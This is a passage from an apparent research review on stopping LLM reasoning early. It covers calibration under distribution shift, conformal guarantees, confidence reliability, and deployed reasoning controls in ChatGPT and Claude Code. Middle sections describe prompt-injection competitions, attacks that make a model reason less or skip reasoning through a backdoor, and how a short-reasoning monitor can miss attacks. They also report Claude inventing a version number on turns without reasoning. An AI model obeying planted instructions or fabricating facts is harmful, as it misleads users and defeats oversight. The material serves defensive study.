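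Trace length explains most of the pattern. Qwen3-8B writes about 1,500 tokens per question on GSM8K, 4,300 on MATH-500 and 6,800 on GPQA. In the 22 pairs where the calibration task had the shorter traces, the static budget missed the target 17 times and the learned rule missed it 16 times. When the calibration task had the longer traces, the static budget missed the target once and the learned rule twice. But static budgets then saved only 6.7%, while a budget calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

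Moving a stopping rule from easier questions to harder ones is dangerous, but it would look good to an operator who watches only the bill. When a static budget set for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K was applied to MATH-500, it cut 70.9% of the tokens, five times what a properly calibrated budget saved there, but lost 22.6% of the questions. The learned rule failed just as often, even though it uses features of each question's own trace, which might have made it more robust.

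Recalibrating on half of the new task's questions brought the average risk back under 5% in all 44 pairs, to at most 3.4% for static budgets and 3.6% for learned rules. The learned rule kept its old classifier and needed only a new threshold. With the Qwen3 models, though, retraining the classifier raised the rule's savings from 23.1% to 28.2%. Smaller calibration sets reduced savings. Static budgets saved 19.1% when calibrated on 200 questions from the new task, compared with 23.8% on the full half. With 50 questions, no policy could pass, and the model always reasoned to the end.

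Wang and colleagues report a more reassuring result in *Conformal Thinking*. With Qwen3-8B, they set thresholds on mathematics problems and applied them to science questions, and vice versa. The test risk stayed below the target as long as they included the statistical margin. They also set thresholds on questions with short traces and applied them to questions with long ones. The risk at the upper threshold rose little, except when the signal was the number of tokens, which amounts to a static budget.

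The lower threshold, which requires more confidence as the number of tokens grows, was less robust. A schedule that suits short traces requires high confidence when a long trace may still be setting up the problem, so the rule stops work on questions that the model would have solved.

The margin may account for much of the difference between the studies. Wang and colleagues used the wide Hoeffding margin, while Dong and colleagues used the tighter binomial test and deployed whichever passing policy used the least compute. A wide margin can absorb a moderate shift, but it is calculated to cover only sampling error. Wang and colleagues say that a shift tends to break every guarantee of this kind, though Dong and colleagues note that moving between benchmarks is a larger change than most production traffic undergoes.

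### What an average can hide

The same failure can occur even if the workload never changes. Suppose that stopping early loses 60% of one kind of question, which makes up 2% of the traffic. Those questions add 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2 percentage points to the overall lost-correct risk. If the policy loses 1% of the remaining questions, the total is about 2.2%, well below 5%.

A calibration set of 500 questions would contain about ten from this group. The operator should expect about 11 losses in all, and the binomial test passes a policy with up to 16. About six of the 11 would come from those ten questions, so someone who sorted the losses by question type might notice the pattern. But in about 6% of calibration sets, the group would have two losses or fewer. Even if none of the ten were lost, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the group's risk was below 26%.

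Dong and colleagues' results by subject suggest that real groups differ in this way. They calibrated policies separately for mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, which made up 399 of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and for the other ten subjects.

| Model | Static budget, all subjects | Static budget, four quantitative subjects | Static budget, other ten subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
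| Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 11.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 27.0% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.2% | 6.1% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 30.2% | 17.5% | 30.3% |

For three of the models, the quantitative subjects allowed far less early stopping than the single budget for all subjects did. This is probably because most of the losses permitted under the single budget fell on those subjects. If all of a 5% risk fell on 40% of the traffic, that part would lose 12.5% of its questions. This explanation is an inference, because the study does not report losses by subject and some of the drop in savings comes from the smaller calibration sets.

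### Guarantees for single questions and named groups

Ideally, the limit would hold for each question separately. Statisticians have shown that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (2012) considers methods that predict a range for an unknown number. If a method guarantees that its range has a 95% chance of containing the number for every individual input, whatever the distribution, then for nearly every input that never recurs exactly, the range must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

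The counterpart for stopping would be to stop a random 5% of questions immediately and let the rest run to the end. Each question, however unusual, then has at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer because it was stopped early, and the operator saves about 5% of the tokens. Vovk's theorem concerns prediction ranges, but early stopping faces the same obstacle. If no calibration question is quite like the new one, the data can't rule out that stopping always fails on questions like it.

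Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, asked for less. They wanted the guarantee to hold in every group that makes up at least a share $\pi$ of the traffic, without anyone having to name the groups. There is a crude way to get this. A group of that size with a risk above $\alpha$ would add more than $\alpha\pi$ to the total, so it is enough to hold the overall risk to

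$$\alpha\pi = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

for a 5% limit in every group of at least 2%. They proved that, for prediction ranges, no method that works for all distributions can do much better. For a stopping rule, certifying a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000 calibration questions without a single loss, and very few rules that stop often would pass.

If the operator names the groups in advance and they don't overlap, it can run Learn then Test in each one, which takes at least 59 questions per group. To have 95% confidence in the limits for ten groups all at once, the operator needs 104 per group. A random sample would need about 2,950 questions to include 59 from a group that is 2% of traffic, but an operator who can recognise the group can collect those 59 directly.

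*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles groups that overlap, such as questions in Spanish and questions about medicine. Its method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on which groups a question belongs to, so coverage holds within every listed group.

To use this method for stopping, an operator could record, for each calibration question, the lowest threshold such that stopping at that threshold or any higher one never loses the correct answer. The method would then estimate a threshold high enough for 95% of the questions in each group. Like conformal risk control, it gives a guarantee only on average over calibration sets. It also doesn't protect groups that the operator didn't list.

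### Confidence on hard questions

If confidence were reliable on hard questions, a stopping rule would let the model keep reasoning on them, and rare groups of questions would need little special handling. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, tests this reliability by asking models to state their confidence with each answer. Its calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. A model that claimed 90% confidence on every question and got 51% right would have an error of 39 points.

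When *Humanity's Last Exam* appeared in 2025, models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80. By late November 2026, the best entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, and the next had 46.5% and 20. But accuracy and calibration don't reliably improve together. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy as the second entry, with a calibration error of 51.

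Wrong answer keys inflate these figures. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the exam. They corrected 1,143 questions and could not settle another 689. The corrections lowered the calibration errors of seven models by 7 to 10 points, to between 32 and 63. GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 on the questions whose text or answer had changed.

Faulty answer keys would distort a stopping certificate in the opposite direction, making the measured risk too low. On those corrected questions, GPT-5.2 scored 14% with the old keys and 52% with the new ones, so an operator who calibrated with the old keys would record most of the model's right answers as wrong. If stopping early lost one of those answers, the loss wouldn't be counted. The error would be largest among the hardest questions.

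Calibration error also doesn't measure whether scores rank right answers above wrong ones, as a stopping threshold requires. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A badly calibrated score, on the other hand, may still rank right answers above wrong ones.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures (10%). The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance. A randomly chosen resolved conjecture had a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unresolved one, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold of 80% would have selected nine conjectures, of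 which the model resolved three.

Reasoning models do better on more ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right of 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for other models. Overconfidence still grew as questions became harder. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found good calibration in mathematics for nearly all of its 15 models, but severe overconfidence on spatial and word-lookup questions. Five of the models scored worse overall than random guessing with confidence set accordingly.

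Recent models also differ in how they use the confidence scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%, so a threshold can do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material surrounded it.

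Training can improve calibration, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that after calibration training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B was well calibrated on competition problems but still poorly calibrated on factual questions.

These studies measure confidence expressed in a model's words, while most stopping rules use token probabilities or activations, so the results are indirect evidence about stopping. Still, they suggest that confidence is least reliable on hard questions and unfamiliar tasks, where premature stops are probably most common.

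### Whether longer reasoning helps

Results conflict on whether a model's confidence becomes more accurate as it reasons for longer. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied tasks with several solutions and found that longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. As the tasks became more complex, models lowered their confidence when they reasoned at length, but stayed confident when they reasoned briefly, even as they missed more and more of the solutions.

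*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. When researchers prompted it to reason for longer, its confidence rose faster than its accuracy beyond a certain reasoning budget. The evidence for a 70-billion-parameter version was incomplete. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result by Lacombe and others, in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

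One plausible explanation is that extra reasoning helps when the model can check its work and hurts when it lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example that fits this explanation. With little reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer a factual question because it was unsure of the date. With more reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong.

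Raising the threshold does little for questions of that kind, since the confidence score may still reach the higher threshold. These questions don't add to lost-correct risk, but the user receives a wrong answer with high confidence, when stopping earlier and admitting doubt would have been more useful.

### What each remedy costs

Dong and colleagues recommend running full reasoning on a sample of live traffic with known answers. This takes little extra computation. If a policy saves 30% of tokens and the operator audits 1% of requests, finishing those traces adds only 0.3% of the tokens that full reasoning on every request would use. Finding the right answers takes more work. As a first check without them, the operator can count how often the early answer differs from the final one, since that share is never below the lost-correct risk.

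Dong and colleagues did not test a method for detecting a change in traffic, but the betting method behind vote certificates would suit the task. After each audited question, the operator multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + s(L - 0.05)$$

where $L$ is 1 for a lost question and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a stake between 0 and 20, chosen beforehand. As before, the wealth has to reach 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. With well-chosen stakes, it would take about 16 audited questions to detect the 22.6% loss from moving Qwen3-8B's static budget from GSM8K to MATH-500. Detecting the 9.8% loss from moving its MMLU-Pro budget to GPQA would take about 160.

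An overall audit would never detect the group that makes up 2% of traffic and loses 60%, because the total risk is below 5%. A separate bet on that group would detect it after about three of its questions, or about 150 random audits, but only if the operator had already named the group.

Once an audit finds a problem, or the operator knows that the traffic has changed, the operator needs at least 59 labelled questions to recalibrate, or 72 to choose between a static budget and a learned rule. Full reasoning is the safe setting until those labels are available.

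**Group thresholds** need labelled questions for every group and a way to recognise the group when a request arrives. They also reduce savings, as the MMLU-Pro results show. For a group where errors are especially harmful, such as questions about drug doses, it may be simpler to turn early stopping off. If the group is 2% of traffic and has traces of typical length, this loses about 2% of the savings.

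An operator can set a minimum budget, a number of tokens that the model must generate before it can stop. This protects every question whose trial answer is right by that point and stays right, and it needs no labels at serving time. The minimum required depends heavily on the task. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, nine in ten of the answers that ended up right had settled by 512 tokens, and the average trace is 932 tokens long. On GPQA, the same level of protection takes 5,835 tokens, more than the average trace of 4,943, so a minimum that protects the hard questions saves few tokens.

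When an answer is doubtful, the system can give up and pass the question to a person or a stronger model. This uses only the ranking of the confidence scores, so they don't need to be calibrated. If the model in the conjecture study had attempted only the 26 problems it rated at 0.7 or higher, it would have made 30% of the attempts and kept six of its nine successes. Users would get no answer to the other three problems unless a person or another model took over. Wang and colleagues' test with longer traces suggests that a rule for giving up calibrated on short questions is likely to abandon long ones that the model could have solved.

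## When someone wants the model to stop at the wrong time

Someone can also change the traffic deliberately by choosing which questions to send. Suppose a stopping rule loses the correct answer on 1% of ordinary questions. A person who knows the answers and tries ordinary questions one by one will find such a question after 100 attempts on average. If the failure repeats, they can keep resubmitting that question, and the rule will lose the correct answer every time. If those requests make up a tenth of all traffic, the lost-correct risk rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

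The calibration still holds for ordinary traffic, of which the rule loses 1%. But the guarantee assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, and questions that someone picked because the rule fails on them are not exchangeable. An attacker can also send as many of these questions as they like, even if they are rare in ordinary traffic. The rule from the previous section that stops a random 5% of requests would keep its limit, since an attacker can't influence the random choice, but it saves very little computation.

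*Stop When Reasoning Converges* also tested stopping reasoning at the first three matching trial answers. Of those answers, 64% were wrong, although the full trace would have been wrong on some of the same questions.

People who spoil the answers to their own questions mostly harm themselves, so an attack is more useful when the answer affects someone else, such as when a model reads a web page with hidden instructions or is supposed to refuse a request. Two public competitions tested such attacks, but neither tested stopping rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI and other organisations, reports 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts for one success. In *Security Challenges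 in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but on a subset of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries.

### Attacks that shorten the reasoning

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, measured how the amount of reasoning affects attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one.

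More reasoning usually made attacks less successful, and in many tests the success rate fell towards zero. In one test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. More reasoning did not clearly help when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that arguably broke none of them.

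The researchers then tested an attack meant to make the model reason less. On o1-mini, it reduced reasoning substantially and succeeded more often than a similar attack without that aim. It was much less effective on o1-preview, although the researchers warn that other prompts might work there. The attack affected the model's own decision about when to stop. The study did not test external stopping rules, which an attacker would have to trigger early by manipulating the confidence score or the trial answers.

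Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect this attack by flagging unusually short reasoning. But most of their other attacks did not change the length of the reasoning much, and some made it longer, so such a monitor would miss them.

Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount, at every level except the lowest. The researchers suggest that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) groups attacks that shorten reasoning with those that lengthen it. Under a fixed budget, attacks that lengthen reasoning can also make a model stop too soon, because it uses up the budget on a distraction and has to answer before it has solved the problem.

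### What newer models show

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied static budgets in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested 12 open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model was about to finish before using its budget, the software made it continue. The table gives approximate results for three of the models.

| Desired behaviour | Model | With 100 tokens | With 16,000 tokens |
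| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer ignores an instruction planted in a document | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| The answer doesn't reveal a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| The model refuses a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| The reasoning trace doesn't follow a planted instruction | DeepSeek 14B | 90% | under 20% |

A larger budget helped the models follow explicit instructions to ignore planted text and protect secrets, but did little for harmful requests. The last row counts what the model writes in its trace, even if its final answer is safe. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, given the text before it, the chance that a trace of $L$ tokens contains something harmful is at least

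$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A shorter trace can therefore be safer when an attacker can read the trace or when the model can take actions while it reasons.

More reasoning also helps less against stronger attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in OpenAI's study, extra reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks using images altered to mislead a model only from 46% to 39%. It also reports that reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks. One open model gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers trained its image-processing part on attacked images, after which the gain was significant.

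*To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes a way to make newer open models, including QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, skip their reasoning almost every time. The method relies on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the model, so the threat comes from whoever supplied or modified the model.

### When the provider profits from more samples

A provider that charges for every sample earns more when sampling continues. To prevent overcharging, a customer could ask the provider to commit to a rule for adaptive sampling and list every answer in order. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that the provider could still overcharge.

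With a threshold of 0.95, the Beta rule stops after four identical answers. If the first four samples all answer A, an honest provider stops and charges for four. A dishonest provider generates a fifth. If it answers B, the provider places it before the last A and reports A, A, A, B, A. The rule now requires six votes for A, so the provider can generate two more samples and charge for seven if both answer A. The model produced all seven, and the reported list doesn't meet the stopping condition until the seventh.

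If the fifth sample had answered A, the provider could not have hidden it and would have had to discard it. Padding therefore works best on hard questions, where the model's answers vary. The table shows how many extra samples per question a provider could add with this method while avoiding the audit described below. Each cell gives the mean, median and 90th percentile.

| Benchmark | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
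| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 13.5, 0, 5 | 6.0, 0, 0 | 3.1, 0, 3 |
| GPQA | 22.8, 0, 17 | 18.2, 0, 7 | 1.0, 0, 0 |
| AIME | 101.0, 5, 63 | 82.0, 3, 56 | 69.6, 3, 40 |

The typical overcharge is small, but a few questions allow hundreds or thousands of extra samples. These numbers come from a simulation that drew repeatedly from stored answers and capped the extra samples at 5,000. The simulation shows that padding is feasible, but it doesn't show that any provider does it.

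The customer can check that the list obeys the rule, but can't see the order in which the provider generated the answers or whether it discarded any. An auditor who knows how often the model gives each answer can calculate how many times as probable the list is under padding as under honest sampling. If the model answers A 80% of the time, this ratio is only 1.6 for the list of seven. The auditor needs a ratio of 10 to keep the chance of accusing an honest provider at or below 10%.

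Auditors can multiply the ratios from many questions, as in a betting test. Five lists like the one above would give a total of 10.5, enough for an accusation, but each list of four identical answers multiplies the total by 0.8. A provider can track this total and pad only when it is low enough, so pooling limits overcharging but doesn't rule it out.

Qiu and colleagues suggest using secure hardware or cryptographic proofs to show that the provider ran the computation honestly, though these may be impractical for proprietary models. Customers can also request one sample at a time and apply the stopping rule themselves. The provider then can't rearrange the answers, but it still controls the length of each trace.

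### Stopping early as a defence

Stopping early can also limit the harm from misleading input. The best evidence comes from Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, though their method stops inside the network and doesn't shorten a reasoning trace. Like the early-exit networks that Habib and Shihab studied, it can save computation by taking a prediction from an earlier layer instead of the last one.

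One study gave models examples with wrong labels before asking a question. Accuracy peaked at a middle layer and then fell, as later layers relied more on the bad examples. The study's exit rule stops at the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model answers without the examples. The rule can't exit in the first half of the layers, where models were often confident in wrong answers.

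They set the threshold with Learn then Test, and compared each answer with the one the model would give without added context. The loss on a question is 1 if the context makes a right answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The average loss stayed within the target on eight classification tasks and one question-answering task. On the question-answering task, the system ignored the supplied text 3.0% of the time when it was misleading and 0.9% of the time when it was helpful.

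This guarantee also limits only the average loss, so an attacker can break it. Suppose half the contexts are harmful and lower accuracy by 20 points, while the other half are helpful and raise it by 10. The average loss is 5 points, which meets a 5% limit. If an attacker makes every context harmful, the loss is 20 points. Wynn and colleagues found that the loss on harmful contexts alone could exceed the limit, and say their method gives no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts.

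For reasoning traces, stopping early is a more natural defence against attacks that waste tokens. An upper confidence threshold may not help, because a distracted model's confidence may never reach it. The lower threshold in *Conformal Thinking* is a better fit because it ends traces that make too little progress. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) notes that existing ways to shorten reasoning don't distinguish excessive checking from repetition, and proposes using the model's attention patterns to do so.

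### How much the defences cover

A minimum budget prevents an attack on the model or the stopping rule from cutting the reasoning below a set length. The results on planted instructions suggest this would help. However, a model can use up the minimum on a distraction, or reach it with a confident wrong answer.

An alarm on short reasoning takes little compute, but most of its alerts will be false if attacks are rare. If it flags the shortest 1% of ordinary traces, and one request in 10,000 is an attack that shortens the reasoning, a million requests would produce about 10,000 false alerts and at most 100 real ones. The operator can still automatically rerun flagged requests with a minimum reasoning budget, which adds little to the total compute. The alarm is less informative if a confidence rule already stops many traces early, because short traces are then normal.

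The operator can also test whether an answer survives a challenge. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, do this whenever the model writes "Wait". The software makes two copies of the trace, asks for the answer in one, and adds a false claim that the earlier reasoning was wrong before asking in the other. It takes four short samples from each copy and computes

$$\text{score} = \alpha J + (1-\alpha)e^{-3|c_1-c_2|}$$

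where $J$ is the overlap between the two sets of answers, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their average confidences, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of each part. Suppose the first copy gives 12 four times and the second gives 12 three times and 15 once. The overlap is 3/5 = 0.6, since the sets share three answers and their combined maximum counts are four for 12 and one for 15. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the score is 0.70. Reasoning continues, because the threshold is at least 0.9.

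This resembles the check that Mo, Zhao and Geng suggested, which uses two differently worded requests. Across seven benchmarks, SABER saved 30.2% to 39.8% of tokens on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the main results on GSM8K and OlympiadBench use whichever of three values of $\alpha$ gave the highest accuracy on that same benchmark. On AIME, accuracy fell by about two points for both Qwen3 models.

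Cheng and colleagues' own software adds the false claim they call adversarial, and they did not test an outside attacker. If a misleading document has convinced the model of a wrong answer, the model may give that answer in both copies. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that answers can be stable and wrong. An attacker who knows about the test could also aim for an answer that passes it.

Calibrating on attacked questions addresses the problem more directly. An operator who collects 59 examples of one kind of attack and finds no losses among them can certify a risk of at most 5% for attacks drawn in the same way. But attackers can change their methods after the operator sets the threshold. Zaremba and colleagues compare training against known attacks to whack-a-mole, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to existing defences get past them.

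Where a wrong answer could cause serious harm and outsiders can influence the input, the safest choice is to turn off external early stopping. This removes the premature stops it causes, but those requests no longer benefit from its savings. An attack could still cause the model to end its own reasoning early, as happened with o1-mini, so the operator would still need a minimum reasoning budget.

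## Thinking less in deployed products: ChatGPT and Claude Code

For most users, the company that runs a reasoning model decides how much it reasons, usually without the kind of confidence threshold that researchers publish. In ChatGPT and Claude, a trained router or the model itself has set the amount of reasoning for each request. Unlike a certified threshold, this approach has no stated error bound. Two episodes, in August 2025 and spring 2026, show how hard it is for users to tell when such a system has reasoned too little.

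### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT ran several models under one name. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, a slower one reasoned about harder problems, and a router chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

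The router chose a model before any reasoning began, so it had no trial answer or confidence score to use. Sending a hard question to the fast model was like stopping the reasoning at zero tokens. Some of these mistakes could also be missing from the router's training data, because a user who receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to switch models, and OpenAI can measure correctness only where it knows the right answer.

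The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been broken for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The outage doesn't show how well the router chose when it was working. Altman also announced changes to the working router's decision boundary, which separates requests that get the fast model from requests that get reasoning. He gave no error rate for the router before or after the changes.

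Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users objected to the lack of control. Some suspected that OpenAI was sending expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI responded by letting users choose a mode.

The usage figures don't fully fit that suspicion. According to The Decoder, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Many people therefore got reasoning they had not been choosing themselves. The figures don't show whether the router used reasoning on the questions that needed it.

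### From automatic switching to a slider

OpenAI has since removed automatic switching from most plans. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the dates for personal plans, and its *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* give the current rules for organisations.

| ChatGPT plan | Automatic reasoning when the user selects the fast "Instant" mode, late 2026 |
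| --- | --- |
| Free and Go | removed in December 2025 |
| Plus and Pro | removed in September 2026, except for safety |
| Business | yes, with a setting to control it |
| Enterprise and Edu | removed, except in workspaces set up for medical routing |

For free users, OpenAI's stated reason was to maximise choice. It also said these users preferred the standard chat experience, and waiting was probably part of the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* notes that reasoning models can take several minutes, and that OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button, which lets users who don't want to wait cut the thinking short.

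Paying ChatGPT users now set the amount of reasoning with a slider, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the same model then gave Plus and Pro users both quick and slower answers. Free users can press a Think button. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* warned Plus and Pro users that typing "think harder" would not change the reasoning level.

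Manual control makes the choice visible, but users still have to judge a question's difficulty before seeing the answer, as the router did. If free users chose reasoning as rarely as they did before the router, many hard questions would again get no reasoning. Even users who choose thinking may get a different model once they use up their allowance, according to the December version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

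The amount of reasoning at a named level can also change over time. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced reasoning at two of GPT-5.2's thinking settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, called Extended. People who chose Extended got less reasoning than before for 25 days, until OpenAI restored it on February 4.

According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models by default match their reasoning to the complexity of the request, within a level that developers can set. The default level is medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash but minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

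In October 2026, the Gemini app replaced its Extended Thinking option with low, medium and high levels (GadgetBond, *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini*, 2026). Google moved free users to "Auto" models at about the same time (Li, *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, 2026). The level only partly determines an answer's quality. The model also matters, and Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* lists only Flash-Lite for people without a paid plan.

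### Claude Code lowers its default effort

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, edits and runs code for a user. In February 2026, it began using Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. Earlier models had a fixed thinking budget. A separate setting, effort, guides how readily and how deeply the model thinks.

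Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the dates of the first two changes below on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. The later dates come from Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which dates the effort change one day later than Cherny did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 9 | Opus 4.6 launches with adaptive thinking |
| March 3 or 4 | Anthropic lowers the default effort from high to medium |
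| March 26 | a new version begins deleting earlier reasoning from some sessions by mistake |
| April 7 | Anthropic reverses the change to the default effort |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the deletion bug |
| April 16 | Anthropic adds an instruction to write less |
| April 20 | Anthropic removes that instruction |

Claude Code announced the lower default in a dialog box and showed the effort level the first few times a user opened it. Some users still missed the change. One told Cherny that he noticed only when the output quality "nosedived", and that repairing the damage took perhaps a day. Most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

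The best-known complaint was an analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) summarises its findings. From late February into early March, according to the analysis, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing with less context. It also made more mistakes and stopped too early more often. The analysis linked these changes to Claude thinking less deeply.

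Cherny disputed part of that evidence. In the analysis, the fall had reached about 67% by late February, before the default effort changed. Adaptive thinking was already in use by then, but Claude Code had also begun to hide the reasoning from users. Cherny said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and that anyone studying locally saved transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

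### Five transcripts

Cherny found more direct evidence after a user sent him the IDs of five sessions. Writing as bcherny, he reported that Claude had invented details on some turns, including a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of a code change's identifier, and a list of software packages. The model had produced no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

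Company records showed that every request in these sessions had used high effort, so the medium default was not the cause. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to some turns. While Anthropic investigated, he suggested a setting that turned adaptive thinking off and gave the model a fixed budget.

This is consistent with a premature stop, but five transcripts aren't enough to establish the cause. The user had submitted the sessions because something went wrong, and Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning were correct. For example, Claude could have skipped reasoning on 100 turns and invented details on only three of them.

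Nobody reported rerunning the same turns with reasoning either. The invented details were facts the model needed to look up, and reasoning can't produce a version number the model doesn't know. Reasoning might have led the model to check, but showing that would take a controlled comparison. Users who tried Cherny's setting reported conflicting results. One said it made a huge difference, while another still got poor results and concluded that turning off adaptive thinking was not the answer.

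The postmortem attributes the complaints to the medium default, the deletion bug and the instruction to write less, and doesn't name adaptive thinking as a cause. Of the three, only the medium default directly reduced how much the model reasoned. The bug deleted reasoning the model had already done, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The instruction limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final responses to 100.

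Cherny's finding may still be right. Anthropic didn't say in the postmortem what its investigation of those turns had found.

### Why internal tests missed the problem

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Initially, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

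The tests did show that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this a good tradeoff. As with lost-correct risk, the average may have hidden a larger loss on hard tasks. Anthropic didn't publish results by type of task, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

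The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A small test can miss a drop of that size. If the original version completes 80% of tasks, a tester needs about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%, assuming independent samples and the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

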